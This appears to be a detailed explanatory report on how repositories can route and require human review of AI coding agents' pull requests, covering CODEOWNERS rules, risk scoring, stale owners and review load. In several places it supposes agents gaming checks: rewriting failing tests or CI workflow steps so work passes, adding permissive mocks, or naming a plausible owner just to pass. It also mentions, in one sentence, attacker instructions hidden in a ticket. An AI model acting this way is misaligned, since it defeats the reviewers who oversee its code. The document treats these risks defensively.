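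Maintainers merged these pull requests less often than others and took longer to review them. But rejection was more closely linked to how complex and wordy a pull request was than to whether it mentioned security. A short, tidy change to the login code could therefore get too little attention, so there is good reason to require a specialist's approval however simple the change looks.

#### Database migrations can be impossible to undo

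Suppose an agent removes an old field from the shop's order form and writes a migration that deletes the matching database column. The tests pass because the test database holds no real orders. Once the migration has run on the live database, reverting the pull request restores the code but not the data. The shop can load a backup, but it may then lose orders placed after the backup was made.

The blog post *CODEOWNERS-Aware Escalation for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which sketches a system for choosing reviewers, lists `db/migrations/**` among its critical paths, along with login code and infrastructure. Path rules work well for migrations because they are normally kept in one directory. Requiring approval before the merge is usually enough, provided no workflow runs an unmerged branch's migrations on the live database.

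Code outside the migrations directory can delete data too. The post's example includes `scripts/backfill_customer_flags.py`, a script with no code owner that would change customer records.

#### Tests and checks judge the change

An agent whose code fails a test may be able to change the test, which is a reason to protect test files. But requiring a specialist's approval for every change to these files would affect almost a quarter of agents' commits. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23% of agents' commits add or modify test files, compared with 13% of other commits.

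Much of that review would be spent on new tests, which are usually welcome, because a path pattern doesn't distinguish between adding a test and deleting one. Milanese (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 114,134 merged pull requests in Java projects and found that those with agent involvement added tests more often than people's pull requests did, and modified or deleted them less often.

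New tests can still be weak. In the study of agents' commits, 36% of agent commits that touched tests added *mocks*, stand-ins for real components, compared with 26% of such commits by others. If a test replaces the card company with a mock that accepts everything, it will pass even if the real company would refuse the charge.

A narrower safeguard is to count the tests. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, describe a tool that blocks a merge if fewer tests ran than before, unless a person has approved the drop. This catches a deleted test but not one the agent has rewritten to accept a wrong answer.

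The workflow that runs the tests deserves stricter protection than the tests. If a pull request edits the workflow, a passing result is no longer independent evidence. In the shop's logging task, for example, the agent edited a workflow step that searches the test output for log lines. If the new search looks for the wrong text, it may find no errors and let the pull request pass.

### How much review these changes get without a rule

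Required approvals would add little if maintainers already looked closely at every change to deployment files. Mohammad Wathiq Soualhi and Basem Suleiman tested something close to this in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*. They studied 26,999 merged pull requests from the AIDev and MOSAIC-3M collections, 2,574 of them by people and the rest by agents. All came from open-source projects with more than 100 stars, dated from June and July 2025, and had merged by the end of August.

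The study used file paths to separate application code from infrastructure (workflows, container settings, server definitions and deployment scripts). About 4.5% of agents' pull requests in each collection changed both kinds of file, as the shop's logging task does.

Such changes tend to be larger, and larger changes take longer to merge whatever they contain. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore paired each mixed pull request with one that changed only application code. Both had to come from the same agent, mainly affect the same kind of directory, use the same family of programming languages and have a similar number of application files. Either both had to touch tests or neither could. This left 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC-3M.

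In AIDev, the mixed pull requests took a median of 16.60 hours to merge, compared with 3.47 hours for the others. A statistical model that adjusted for the remaining differences estimated that the mixed ones took 3.24 times as long, with CI files and server definitions causing most of the delay. But the median difference within a pair was only 0.84 hours, so much of the gap probably comes from long waits for some pull requests. The MOSAIC-3M pairs showed no reliable difference.

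Many of the pull requests merged with no comment or review from anyone but the author:

| Merged without outside comment or review | Application code only | Application and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Adding infrastructure changes to a pull request made silent merges slightly less common in AIDev. It seems to have made them more common in MOSAIC-3M, although 80 pairs are too few to be sure. Touching infrastructure did not reliably bring in a reviewer in either collection. Mixed pull requests that merged silently took a median of about half an hour, while those that people reviewed took a median of 49.80 hours in AIDev and 15.59 hours in MOSAIC-3M.

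#### Whether maintainers were hurrying their own work through

Core maintainers may merge their own agents' changes without review, which would explain the silent merges even if projects don't otherwise review agents' code less. To test this, the study looked at 2,232 pull requests in MOSAIC-3M from accounts with no formal role in the project, covering all kinds of changes, not only infrastructure. People's pull requests got an outside review 82.7% of the time, compared with 63.6% for agents'. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents' pull requests. A difference in odds can look larger than the difference in percentages, but the unadjusted gap of 19 percentage points is still large.

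The comparison doesn't fully rule out that explanation. An agent with its own bot account may have no formal role in a project even if a core maintainer gave it the task. Silent merges may also have had more attention than the records show, since whoever merged the change could have read it without commenting.

The data have other gaps. The study includes only merged pull requests, so it can't show how often reviewers stopped a bad one. AIDev lacked usable file lists for 5,004 (94.5%) of Claude Code's pull requests, so it provides little evidence about that agent. Agents have also changed a great deal since mid-2025.

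The analysis also doesn't separate projects that had path rules from those that didn't, so it can't show how well the rules work. But it shows that many maintainers of popular projects merged agents' infrastructure changes without a recorded review when they were allowed to. That is enough reason for the shop to require approval for changes to workflow files.

### Where paths mislead

#### A shared function outside the protected directories

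The shop's hardest case is the edit to `lib/log.ts` that puts card numbers in the logs. Protecting `/lib/` would catch it, but it would also require the same specialists to review every change to a date format or a spelling helper.

How far a change reaches depends on what uses the code. Tiwari and colleagues calculate this by following the import statements between a project's directories. They include the directories a change edits and every directory that depends on them, directly or indirectly. In FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, 171 of 195 directories import the main package. An edit to that package can therefore affect most of the project, but the package's path doesn't show this.

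The shop could use the same method to find that `/payments/` and `/auth/` both depend on `/lib/`, then ask their owners about changes to the `/lib/` functions their code uses. Import statements don't show every dependency, though. *Software World Models* (2026) points out that parts of a system also depend on each other through shared data, database structures and configuration. For example, two services may read the same database table without importing each other's code.

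GitHub applies path rules to changed files, but a fault can also depend on code that nobody changed. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* that involves Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. A change made one part of the program expect a different kind of table number, but another, unchanged part still supplied the old kind. At the shop, an agent could similarly reverse the order in which `lib/log.ts` takes a message and a customer's details. If the agent didn't update `payments/refund.ts` to match, that file wouldn't appear in the pull request and GitHub wouldn't ask the payments team to review it.

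#### New directories and moved files

Suppose the shop starts selling subscriptions and an agent puts the new code in `/billing/`. None of the shop's specialist patterns match that path, so the asterisk line in the CODEOWNERS file makes the development team its owner. Code that charges cards every month can then be merged without the payments team's approval.

To find the problem, the shop would have to look for directories that have only the default owner, because the asterisk gives every file an owner and a search for unowned files would find nothing. In projects without a default owner, new code may have no owner. Lulla and colleagues found that CODEOWNERS files usually cover either at most 10% of a project's files or at least 90%. A new directory in a project from the first group will probably fall outside the patterns.

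Reversing the list is safer. In the required reviewer rule, the shop could protect everything except a few directories it considers harmless:

```
**/*
!docs/**/*
!translations/**/*
```

A new directory is then protected as soon as it is created. But the named team has to approve far more changes, so this approach suits a small repository full of sensitive code better than the shop's main repository.

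Moving a file can leave code unprotected, just as creating a new directory can. If an agent asked to tidy the project moves `payments/charge.ts` to `lib/charge.ts`, the pattern for `/payments/` no longer matches the file once the move has merged. Later changes to the card code can then merge without the payments team's approval. The shop should move a harmless file to test whether GitHub requests approval from the old directory's owners.

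Whoever approves moving a protected file should make sure the same pull request adds a line for the new location to the CODEOWNERS file, and an administrator should update any rulesets.

Copies are harder to notice. An agent might copy `charge.ts` into `/billing/` and adapt it there without changing anything in `/payments/`. If the payments team later fixes a mistake in the original, the copy will still have it.

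#### Harmless edits in dangerous places

If an agent fixes a typo in a comment in `auth/session.ts`, the security team has to approve the change, even though it can't affect anyone's login. The team could exempt documentation with a pattern such as `!auth/**/*.md`, but no path pattern can exempt comments inside a code file.

One unnecessary approval takes little effort, but many of them can lead the team to review carelessly. Narrower patterns trigger fewer unnecessary approvals but miss more real problems.

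The shop can estimate both kinds of error from its own history. It could count how many of the last 100 agent pull requests that touched protected paths really needed a specialist, and how many past outages and security problems began in files that its patterns cover. If half of those problems began in `/lib/`, adding more patterns for `/payments/` won't help much.

### Routing by assessed risk

Besides checking a change's location, a team can have a program estimate how dangerous the change is and send riskier ones to more or better-qualified reviewers. The idea is popular, appearing in 14 of the documents that *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) collected on the future of pull requests. Harness, which sells code-hosting software, already groups the changes in a pull request by risk instead of by file.

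#### A simple score for the shop

The blog post on escalation proposes a score that anyone can work out by hand. A change gets one point for each top-level directory it touches and three for each file in a critical directory. A file without an owner adds three points. A file with an inactive owner adds two, as does a file whose summary contains a word such as "token" or "secret". At four points the change needs an extra reviewer, and at seven it needs a central team such as security.

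If the shop lists `/auth/`, `/payments/`, `/db/migrations/` and `/.github/workflows/` as critical, the score gives these results:

| Change | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All four logging edits | 4 + 9 = 13 | Central team |
| Spelling correction in `auth/session.ts` | 1 + 3 = 4 | Extra reviewer |
| `lib/log.ts` alone, now logging card numbers | 1 | Usual owner |

The score rates the four-file change sensibly but ranks the other two in the wrong order. Most of the points come from paths, so it repeats the mistakes of path rules. *CODEOWNERS-Aware Escalation for AI Coding Agents* is a design sketch and reports no tests of how well the score works.

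The score in *Assay* uses other information. Half of it depends on how many commits a directory has had in the past 90 days, up to 20, and half on how many other directories import it, up to 10. Suppose `/lib/` has had four commits and 12 directories import it, while `/payments/` has also had four but only one directory imports it. Their scores are:

- `/lib/`: ½ × 4/20 + ½ × 1 = 0.60
- `/payments/`: ½ × 4/20 + ½ × 1/10 = 0.15

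This score would draw attention to the logging function, which the path rules missed. But it rates the card code as fairly safe, because neither number reflects the harm of charging a customer twice. The path rule is right to protect that code. The two methods fail on different files, which is a good reason to use them together.

#### What Meta's system can and can't detect

Meta has gone much further with RADAR, a system that approves low-risk changes without waiting for a person. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A trained model first estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious failure in a live service. A language model then reads the code, and the change must also pass automatic checks. The paper reports that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

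The risk model can catch 60% of the changes that cause such failures by flagging 10% of all changes. That is far better than chance, but the model still misses 40% of them. Changes that RADAR reviewed led to serious failures at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so we would expect a low rate even if its review added nothing.

Adams and colleagues write that checks on file paths and other metadata "cannot determine what a code change actually does", so they have a language model read the code. The model could recognize the spelling correction in `auth/session.ts` as harmless, since its list of safe signs includes changes to comments.

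The same list includes added logging. Exposed secrets count as a sign of danger, so the decision on `lib/log.ts` would depend on whether the model detects that the logged data can include card numbers. Like a human reviewer, it would have to trace the call back to the payment code to find this.

RADAR also keeps some path rules, even though Meta has a trained model and a very large record of past changes. It won't automatically approve changes that people write to files on certain blocklists, and it excludes all code that falls under US financial reporting law, whoever wrote the change.

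#### Errors in the risk assessment

AI reviewers can miss many security flaws. Yang and colleagues gave eight leading models 265 real changes that had introduced them, mostly into large projects such as Firefox. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and 23 were missed by all eight.

The models may be more useful for choosing a reviewer than these results suggest. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation, and such a report can still bring in the right specialist. But the models often wrote nearly the same report after someone had fixed the flaw, so a system that acted on every report would also cause false alarms.

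Some systems predict how much review a change will need rather than how dangerous it is. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, trained a model to find the ag^ents' pull requests that would need the most comments and reviews. By checking the top 20% of its ranking, maintainers would find 69% of them. Size was one of the strongest predictors, and the cases the model missed included small changes that looked safe. A dangerous edit, such as one that turns off password checks, can be one line long and need no discussion.

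Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, recommend using predictions of acceptance and review effort only as advice. The greatest danger, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), is that a system rates a risky change as safe and lets it skip careful review. The paper suggests having someone check these routing decisions too.

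The shop can avoid most of that danger by letting the risk assessment add reviewers but never remove them. The payments team would still have to approve every change to `/payments/`, however low the score. If the program detected that `lib/log.ts` now receives card numbers, it would request a review from the payments team for that file as well. A mistaken low score would leave the shop no worse off than with path rules alone, and a mistaken high score would cause one unnecessary review. However, the security team would still have to approve spelling corrections in `/auth/`.

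The program's list of critical directories and its thresholds belong on a protected path too, for the same reason as the CODEOWNERS file.

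## Whether named owners review, and how ownership files go stale

Sending a change to the payments team helps only if its members know the payment code and respond. The third premise behind path rules is that the named owner is the right person to judge the code and is still there, but GitHub can't check either. The best evidence on what named owners do comes from Lulla and colleagues' study of popular projects, which also supplied the earlier figures on patterns in CODEOWNERS files.

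### How often owners take part

Lulla and colleagues found a CODEOWNERS file in only 6.75% of GitHub's 10,000 most-starred repositories. Projects with the file had a median of 204 contributors, compared with 135 in a sample of projects without it. The median file had two rules, and 40% of the files had only one.

The researchers collected 844,492 pull requests from 222 randomly chosen active projects. A code owner reviewed, approved or merged 19.07% of them.

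That figure includes pull requests that changed no owned file. Owners reviewed about a quarter of the pull requests that did change one. The rate was 24.0% in projects whose CODEOWNERS file covered at most 10% of their files and 26.3% in projects where it covered at least 90%.

The study also reports a higher figure, about 40%, but it counts each project once, however busy the project is, so it is a share of projects and not of pull requests. The researchers took 81 projects from each of those two groups and looked at each project's latest merged pull request that changed an owned file. An owner had taken part in 38.27% of the first group and 41.98% of the second.

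#### Hidden teams and hidden settings

All these rates are probably too low, because GitHub doesn't show outsiders who belongs to a private team. If a line names `@shop/payments`, a researcher can't tell whether the reviewer is on that team. Two thirds of the pull requests that changed owned files touched only team-owned files, and the study recorded no owner taking part in any of those pull requests.

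The researchers also couldn't see whether a project required its owners' approval, because GitHub doesn't publish the history of that setting. But approval was probably not required in most of the 120 projects where at least ten pull requests had changed files with a named individual as owner. If it had been, nearly all of those pull requests should have had an owner's approval. The researchers found that only 15 of the 120 projects had it on 90% or more of them, and the median project had it on 41%.

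Most of these projects were therefore probably using the file only to request reviews, so their figures are weak evidence about what owners do when GitHub blocks a merge without their approval. They are better evidence that, if the shop relies on requests alone, many changes to owned files will merge before an owner has approved them.

### Whether the owners are the right people

Many individual owners are not among their project's 100 most frequent committers. They may have left, or they may mainly review. Lulla and colleagues looked up ten of these owners at random. Between 2022 and 2024, three of the ten made no commits, opened no pull requests and reviewed nothing, including one owner each in TensorFlow and DefinitelyTyped, two very large projects. Another had written some code but reviewed none. An owner in NixOS's package collection, however, had made 340 commits and reviewed 127 pull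 requests but still ranked outside the top 100. Ten people are too few to estimate how many owners are inactive, but the sample shows that a well-known project can keep an inactive owner on its list.

Pull requests in which owners took part had about as many comments and reviews as those involving people who had written much of the code. These counts measure only activity, so they can't show whether an owner noticed an important mistake.

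The study also compared the year before adopting the file with the year after in the 139 projects that named individuals. The owners' review work rose by 61% and pull requests rose by 27%, so owners did 26% more review work per pull request. Total human review per pull request rose by only 2%. The owners' share of it rose from 20% to 25%, while the share done by other developers who had written at least 5% of a file fell from 45% to 32%.

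So the file seems to shift review work toward the people it names without adding much. Some of the shift may have other causes, since the share of developers in neither group also grew, from 35% to 43%. Still, a shop that names two payments engineers as owners should expect them to review more and their colleagues to review less. That helps if the two know the card code best, but hurts if the shop chose them because their names were already in the file.

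The data end on 9 October 2024, before most coding agents began opening their own pull requests. They can't show whether owners treat an agent's change differently from a colleague's.

### What a stale entry does to a merge

An ownership entry is *stale* when it no longer matches the files that exist or the people who maintain the code. If a stale entry blocks a merge, somebody complains and fixes the line, but nobody has a reason to complain about one that removes the approval requirement.

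GitHub says it doesn't assign a code owner if a line names a user or team that doesn't exist or has insufficient access. The requirement for code-owner approval applies only to "code with a code owner", according to GitHub's page on protected branches. A line that names someone who has left should therefore no longer require approval from any particular person, and the change would need only the general minimum number of approvals.

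The only direct test of stale ownership files is old. *GitHub CODEOWNERS* (Valtman, 2022) reports what happened with deliberately broken files in repositories that required at least one approval. Valtman runs Arnica, which sells a tool for repairing such files. One file named a user who had left the organization and another who had never existed. Although owner approval was required, anyone with write access except the author could approve the change. When a file named a team with no members, GitHub blocked the merge until an administrator overrode the rule or added someone to the team.

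It is less clear what happens when a code owner loses write access. In Valtman's tests, GitHub blocked the merge when the named user or team had only read access. GitHub's documentation treats insufficient access the same as a nonexistent name, which suggests that approval from anyone with write access should be enough. The test doesn't contradict this, because the approval that failed came from the owner without write access and wouldn't have counted anyway. However, Valtman's summary says GitHub enforces the rule whenever the named user or team exists, though the behavior may have changed since 2022. The shop can check with a harmless pull request.

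| What has changed | Likely effect when owner approval is required |
|---|---|
| The only named person has left the organization | Any writer can approve |
| Somebody deleted or renamed the team | Probably the same, because the old name no longer exists |
| The team still exists but is empty | The merge is stuck |
| The person or team has lost write access | Stuck in Valtman's test; GitHub's wording suggests any writer can approve |
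| The team has lost write access, but one member has it separately | That member can approve but gets no email about it |
| Somebody moved the directory, or it is new and has no line | The default owner can approve, or any writer if there is no default |
| The owner has changed jobs but kept access | The old owner can still approve |

Suppose the shop's line for `/payments/` names only `@lee`, an engineer who has left the company. An agent opens a pull request that changes `payments/charge.ts`, a frontend developer approves it, and GitHub merges it without a warning. If administrators have also allowed Copilot's approvals to count for that path, the change might not need a person's approval.

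GitHub's page doesn't specify whether GitHub falls back to an earlier matching line when the last one names no valid owner. If it does, the asterisk line would make the development team the owner of the card code. Otherwise, the code has no owner. Neither outcome brings in a reviewer who knows payments, but only the fallback prevents people with write access who aren't on the development team from giving the required approval. The tooltip on the shield icon should show which outcome applies.

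GitLab also prioritizes merging over enforcing the rule. Its *Troubleshooting Code Owners* page explains that when a rule names an owner who isn't a direct member of the project, GitLab approves the rule automatically to unblock the merge. The page also warns that the code-owner file keeps the old name when a user or group is renamed. A team that moves between platforms should repeat its tests, because the same invalid owner name can have different effects.

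The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to detect. An engineer who moved from payments to marketing software two years ago still has a valid account and write access, and is still listed in the file. GitHub therefore reports no error, and the engineer's approval satisfies the rule.

### How agents speed up the drift

Ownership could change quickly in large companies even before AI agents arrived. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook, now Meta, tracks who owns its software. In one of its bigger repositories, about 100,000 source files were added, changed or deleted each day. Among about 100,000 scheduled data jobs, owners changed about 10,000 times in four months, partly because of a campaign to correct the records.

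Agents add to this by moving files. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined 3,907 commits in which agents deliberately reorganized Java code. Moving a class tied for the most common of the larger kinds of change, at 5.3% of all the changes the researchers detected. It wasn't among the top three in earlier data on human developers. A Java class normally sits in a folder that matches its package, so moving the class usually moves its file too.

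Only 136 of the commits moved any classes, and five of those accounted for 32% of all the moves, or roughly 110 classes each. A reviewer of a pull request that size will probably check that the program still builds, but may not think to compare a hundred new locations with the CODEOWNERS file. The study didn't check whether the moves took files away from their owners, and many would have stayed within one team's area. About 89% of the 14,998 commits the study started from came from OpenAI Codex, so other agents may behave differently.

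Choosing an owner for a new directory is also harder when an agent wrote the code. If an agent wrote the subscription code in `/billing/` from a two-sentence request, perhaps nobody at the shop has ever worked through it, whereas a developer who had written it by hand would be the obvious person to ask, even with no line in the file. The shop therefore needs to choose an owner while the person who reviewed the pull request still remembers the code.

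### Finding stale entries

GitHub highlights errors when someone opens the CODEOWNERS file on the website, but people rarely open it. Since GitHub's *CODEOWNERS improvements* (2022), programs can request the same errors through an API. These include unknown owners as well as bad syntax. In a test that Grant wrote for a Java library, the response for a made-up username is the error "Unknown owner", with advice to make sure that the user exists and has write access.

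A daily script that reads this list would have caught Lee's departure by Saturday. It has to run on a schedule because nobody opens a pull request when an engineer leaves or an administrator removes a team's access. Gerrit, an open-source code-review system with its own code-owner files, recommends regular checks because a file can develop problems after it is merged. By default, Gerrit also rejects invalid owner files when someone uploads them. A GitHub team would have to build that check itself.

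GitHub also publishes cleanowners, a tool that removes people who have left. GitHub's *Keeping repository maintainer information accurate* (2024) gives an example that runs every Saturday and opens a pull request if the ownership file needs changing. In the example, one of a repository's two maintainers has left the company, and the tool proposes deleting that person's name.

Deleting a name is less safe when it is the only one on the line. If the tool reduced `/payments/ @lee` to `/payments/`, the payments code would still have no valid owner, but GitHub would no longer report an error. Whoever reviews the tool's pull request should look for lines that have lost their last name and add a new owner before merging. In its description of the tool, GitHub suggests pairing it with others that propose new owners or check the file.

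The tool may also miss teams that an organization has removed. A March 2024 request to handle them was among the open issues for cleanowners on GitHub. The shop should test this with a spare team before relying on the tool.

#### A test for the files that matter most

Neither tool can detect that `payments/charge.ts` has the wrong owner if that owner is a real team with write access. The command-line tool described in pkg.go.dev's *gh-codeowners* (2025) can list files without an owner, but that won't help if the ownership file sets a default owner.

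A better method is to write down who should own a few important files and have a test compare that list with the CODEOWNERS file:

```
payments/charge.ts             @shop/payments
auth/session.ts                @shop/security
.github/workflows/deploy.yml   @shop/platform
.github/CODEOWNERS             @shop/platform
```

For each line, the test would check that the file still exists at that path, that the last matching line in the CODEOWNERS file names the expected team, and that the team has write access and at least two human members. If an agent moved `charge.ts` to `/lib/`, the first check would fail on the agent's own pull request, before the card code lost its owner. The second check would catch a badly placed line such as the `*.ts` one.

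The shop should run the test on every pull request and once a day. The daily run catches departures, and the pull-request run catches moved files. Reading team membership requires a credential that the shop wouldn't want to expose to an agent's branch, so the membership check should run only in the daily job. The list of expected owners needs its own protected path, or an agent could edit it to make a failing test pass.

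New directories need another check, since nobody can list them in advance. The test could fail whenever a pull request creates a top-level directory that only the catch-all asterisk rule matches. GitHub once used a stricter automatic check on its own main codebase, which rejected any new or changed file until its ownership information was complete (GitHub, 2021). This is a convenient time to record ownership, because somebody is already reading the code. But an agent that has to name an owner to finish its task may pick a plausible team just to pass, so a person from that team should have to confirm the choice.

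None of these checks show whether the team's members understand the code. The organization has to ask them to find out, perhaps twice a year, or see whether anyone on the team has recently reviewed a change to that code.

### Owners that outlast a person

The simplest improvement is to name teams instead of individuals, as is already mandatory under the required reviewer rule. SSW's *Team as code owners* points out that a list of individuals duplicates the team membership a company already maintains.

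Teams are also safer owners than individuals when people leave. In Valtman's tests, when an individual owner had left, anyone with write access could approve changes to the code, whereas an empty team blocked the merge. The block is annoying, but the organization will notice it the same day. However, a team can lose its expertise long before it is empty.

Companies that already record which team runs each service can copy owners from that list. GitHub describes doing this for whole repositories in *How GitHub gave every repository a durable owner*. In early 2025, its main internal organization had more than 11,000 repositories in use, most without a clear owner, which slowed the replacement of leaked passwords and keys. Copying owners from the company's service catalogue covered about 1,500 repositories before anyone had to fill in a form.

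For the rest, GitHub asked people to name a service, a team or an individual as the owner. A program checked each answer. Individuals had to be current members of the organization, and teams had to exist and have at least two members. If a repository had no valid owner after 30 days, GitHub made it read-only. The effort took less than 45 days and left about 3,000 repositories in use, each with a confirmed owner, and about 8,000 archived. GitHub now flags a repository within an hour of it losing its owner.

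The shop could generate part of its CODEOWNERS file from its own catalogue. After a reorganization, it would update the catalogue once and a script would update every repository. But a catalogue usually records who runs a service, and one service's code can include login functions, database migrations and workflows that need different specialists. The shop would still have to write the lines for those specialists by hand and place them below the generated ones.

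A catalogue can also be wrong. After an internal incident, GitHub realized that bad data could make its program archive thousands of repositories that had valid owners. It changed the program to stop and alert someone if a run is about to take an unusually large number of actions. A script that rewrites CODEOWNERS files needs the same safeguard, because one faulty export could remove every specialist owner in the company.

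### Inferring owners from activity

A company without a good catalogue can try to work out owners from what people do. Ahlgren and colleagues describe Ownesty, a system Facebook built for this. It uses logs of who has worked with a file, database table or setting to draw up a shortlist of between 3 and 100 candidates, and a trained model ranks them. People accept or reject the suggestion, and their decisions become training data for the next version. Facebook preferred simple decision trees so that a person could see why the model had suggested a name.

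The paper gives no accuracy figures, but it discusses cases that are hard for the method. Sometimes the best candidates have just left the team or the company, and no ranking of the remaining people will find someone who knows the code. Several people may also be about equally suitable. Ownership is also partly negotiated, since a person can refuse a suggestion or pass it to a colleague for reasons that don't appear in any log.

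A newer system uses AI agents to identify the owners of cloud resources, such as servers and databases. In *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) tested it on 100 resources in one organization. The agents search work tickets, code history, audit logs and staff directories, then name people or teams and cite the records that connect each one to the resource. The system excludes service accounts and people who have left. If an automated pipeline created a resource, the agents look for the ticket or commit behind it and consider the people named there.

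The researchers weighted each owner by the strength of the connection, so the person who built a database counted for more than someone who once mentioned it. By that measure, the system found 92.1% of the owners, and 86.6% of its proposals were correct. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent with no special knowledge of the organization, found 54.8% of the owners, and 77.4% of its proposals were correct.

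These figures are encouraging, but the researchers work for Sola Security, a security company, and tested their own design. They had no official list of owners to compare with, so they pooled the candidates that the two systems found and checked them against the records. This means that an owner whom both systems missed doesn't lower the score. The test covered cloud resources, and the results may not hold for directories of code. Even at 86.6%, too many suggestions are wrong for a program to write them directly into a file that decides who can approve changes to card payments.

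#### When agents did the work

Activity becomes a poorer guide to ownership as agents write more of the code. If Copilot edits `payments/charge.ts` for a logging change, a system that traces the commit to its human co-author would link the file to the developer who requested the change, though that developer may never have opened it. With a command-line agent, the system may not even be able to detect that an agent was involved.

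Reviews are probably a better signal for the shop's purpose. Detailed comments from an engineer on several changes to the refund code are reasonable evidence that the engineer understands it, whoever wrote the changes. An approval with no comments is very weak evidence. Reviews are also an imperfect signal because some developers let agents submit them under their names, as Manji did at Bashi AI.

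Recent activity is more useful for questioning an owner than for choosing one. If nobody on the payments team has reviewed or changed anything in `/payments/` for six months, while three people from another team have, the code-owner entry needs rechecking. The payments team may still be the right owner if the code seldom changes.

### Letting an agent propose the correction

An agent is well suited to much of the dull work of keeping the file current. Once a week it could read the error list, search the history for moved files, find directories that have only the default owner, and open a pull request proposing changes. It should give the reason and evidence for each changed line, for example that `@lee` left in March and two named engineers have reviewed most of the payment changes since then.

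The risk is that the agent would be editing the rules that decide who reviews agents. A wrong line could hand the card code to a team that approves everything, and the mistake could come from a misread log or from instructions that an attacker hid in a ticket. The platform team should therefore have to approve each proposal, as it does for any other edit to the file. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the shop could also restrict this agent to a single file:

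```
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    protected-files: request-review
    allowed-files:
      - .github/CODEOWNERS
```

The agent then can't change the owner and the code together. The `request-review` policy is necessary here because `CODEOWNERS` is on the default protected list, and `blocked` would reject every proposal to change it.

The platform team also needs to see what a new line will do, and it shouldn't have to take the agent's word for it. A short script can compare the old and new files and list every path whose owner would change:

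```
payments/charge.ts     @lee      ->  @shop/payments
payments/refund.ts     @lee      ->  @shop/payments
billing/renew.ts       @shop/dev ->  @shop/payments
```

If the proposal is meant to replace one departed engineer but the list contains 400 files, the pattern is wrong. The script can reject proposals above a set limit, as GitHub's program does when its catalogue looks faulty.

The platform team's approval shows that the edit to the ownership file is acceptable, but not that the payments team has agreed to own `/billing/`. A team that first learns of its new duty from a review request may ignore the request. The agent can mention the proposed owners in the pull request, and the platform team can wait for one of them to accept before approving it.

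## Review load when one agent change touches many owners' files

An accurate CODEOWNERS file can make a broad change harder to merge. The more specialist teams a company divides its code among, the more of them have to approve a change to the whole repository. The shop's logging task needed approval from four teams. Suppose a larger retailer keeps the code of 40 teams in one repository, requires code owners' approval, and gives an agent the same task. The agent edits 10,000 files, and nobody can merge the pull request until all 40 teams approve it. The case for path rules depends on each team having time to read its part.

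### Why one request reaches so many teams

Pan's *CODEOWNERS for the Fleet* (2026) describes a very similar case, in which an agent told to replace every deprecated logging call changes files in 400 directories. GitHub sends review requests to 40 teams that had no warning. The requests come from a bot's account, and the person who started the bot may not know which teams GitHub has notified. Developers mostly change code that their own team owns, and they usually warn other teams before changing theirs.

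Google had this problem before coding agents existed, because its tools for automatic edits improved. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, explains that writing a change once took about as much effort as reviewing it, which limited how much one engineer could propose. Better tools let a single engineer create work for reviewers across the company. Agents let anyone who can describe an edit in a sentence do the same.

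Such sweeps are probably a small part of what agents do. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, but the number of files in each stayed about the same, so most probably involved no more owners than before. But when a sweep does come, its reviewers already have more to read than they used to.

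### A queue that is already long

In September 2026, GitHub counted 110 million pull requests that began with an agent's draft, about six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The agents' share rose from 17% to more than 40%, which implies total pull requests more than doubled in six months.

The visible share in public projects is lower. Amplifying (2026), which publishes an index of coding agents, found signs of an agent in 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests. That count misses agents that work under a developer's name and leave no trace.

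*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb says the number grew because creating a pull request now takes much less effort than reviewing one.

At the company studied by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month.

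Automated reviewers may not shorten the review queue. Tunc (2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 2025 (*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*). People's pull requests went through review more efficiently afterwards, but bots' pull requests took longer to review and merge. Maintainers' workload rose because more pull requests came in.

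Average merge times for agents' pull requests are a poor guide to how long a required owner will take, because many of those pull requests merge without outside review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that every agent it examined had its pull requests merged faster than people's, on average. But *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* found that between 49% and 79% of agents' merged pull requests, depending on the data set, had no outside comment or review. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of merged agent pull requests merged within six minutes, whereas those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours.

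### How long 40 approvals take

A simple model can roughly estimate the retailer's wait. Assume that each team takes one day on average to approve, that the teams respond independently, and that a team's chance of responding in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has had the request. Response times then follow an *exponential distribution* with a median of 16.6 hours. That is at least plausible, since agents' reviewed infrastructure changes took about as long in one of the infrastructure study's data sets.

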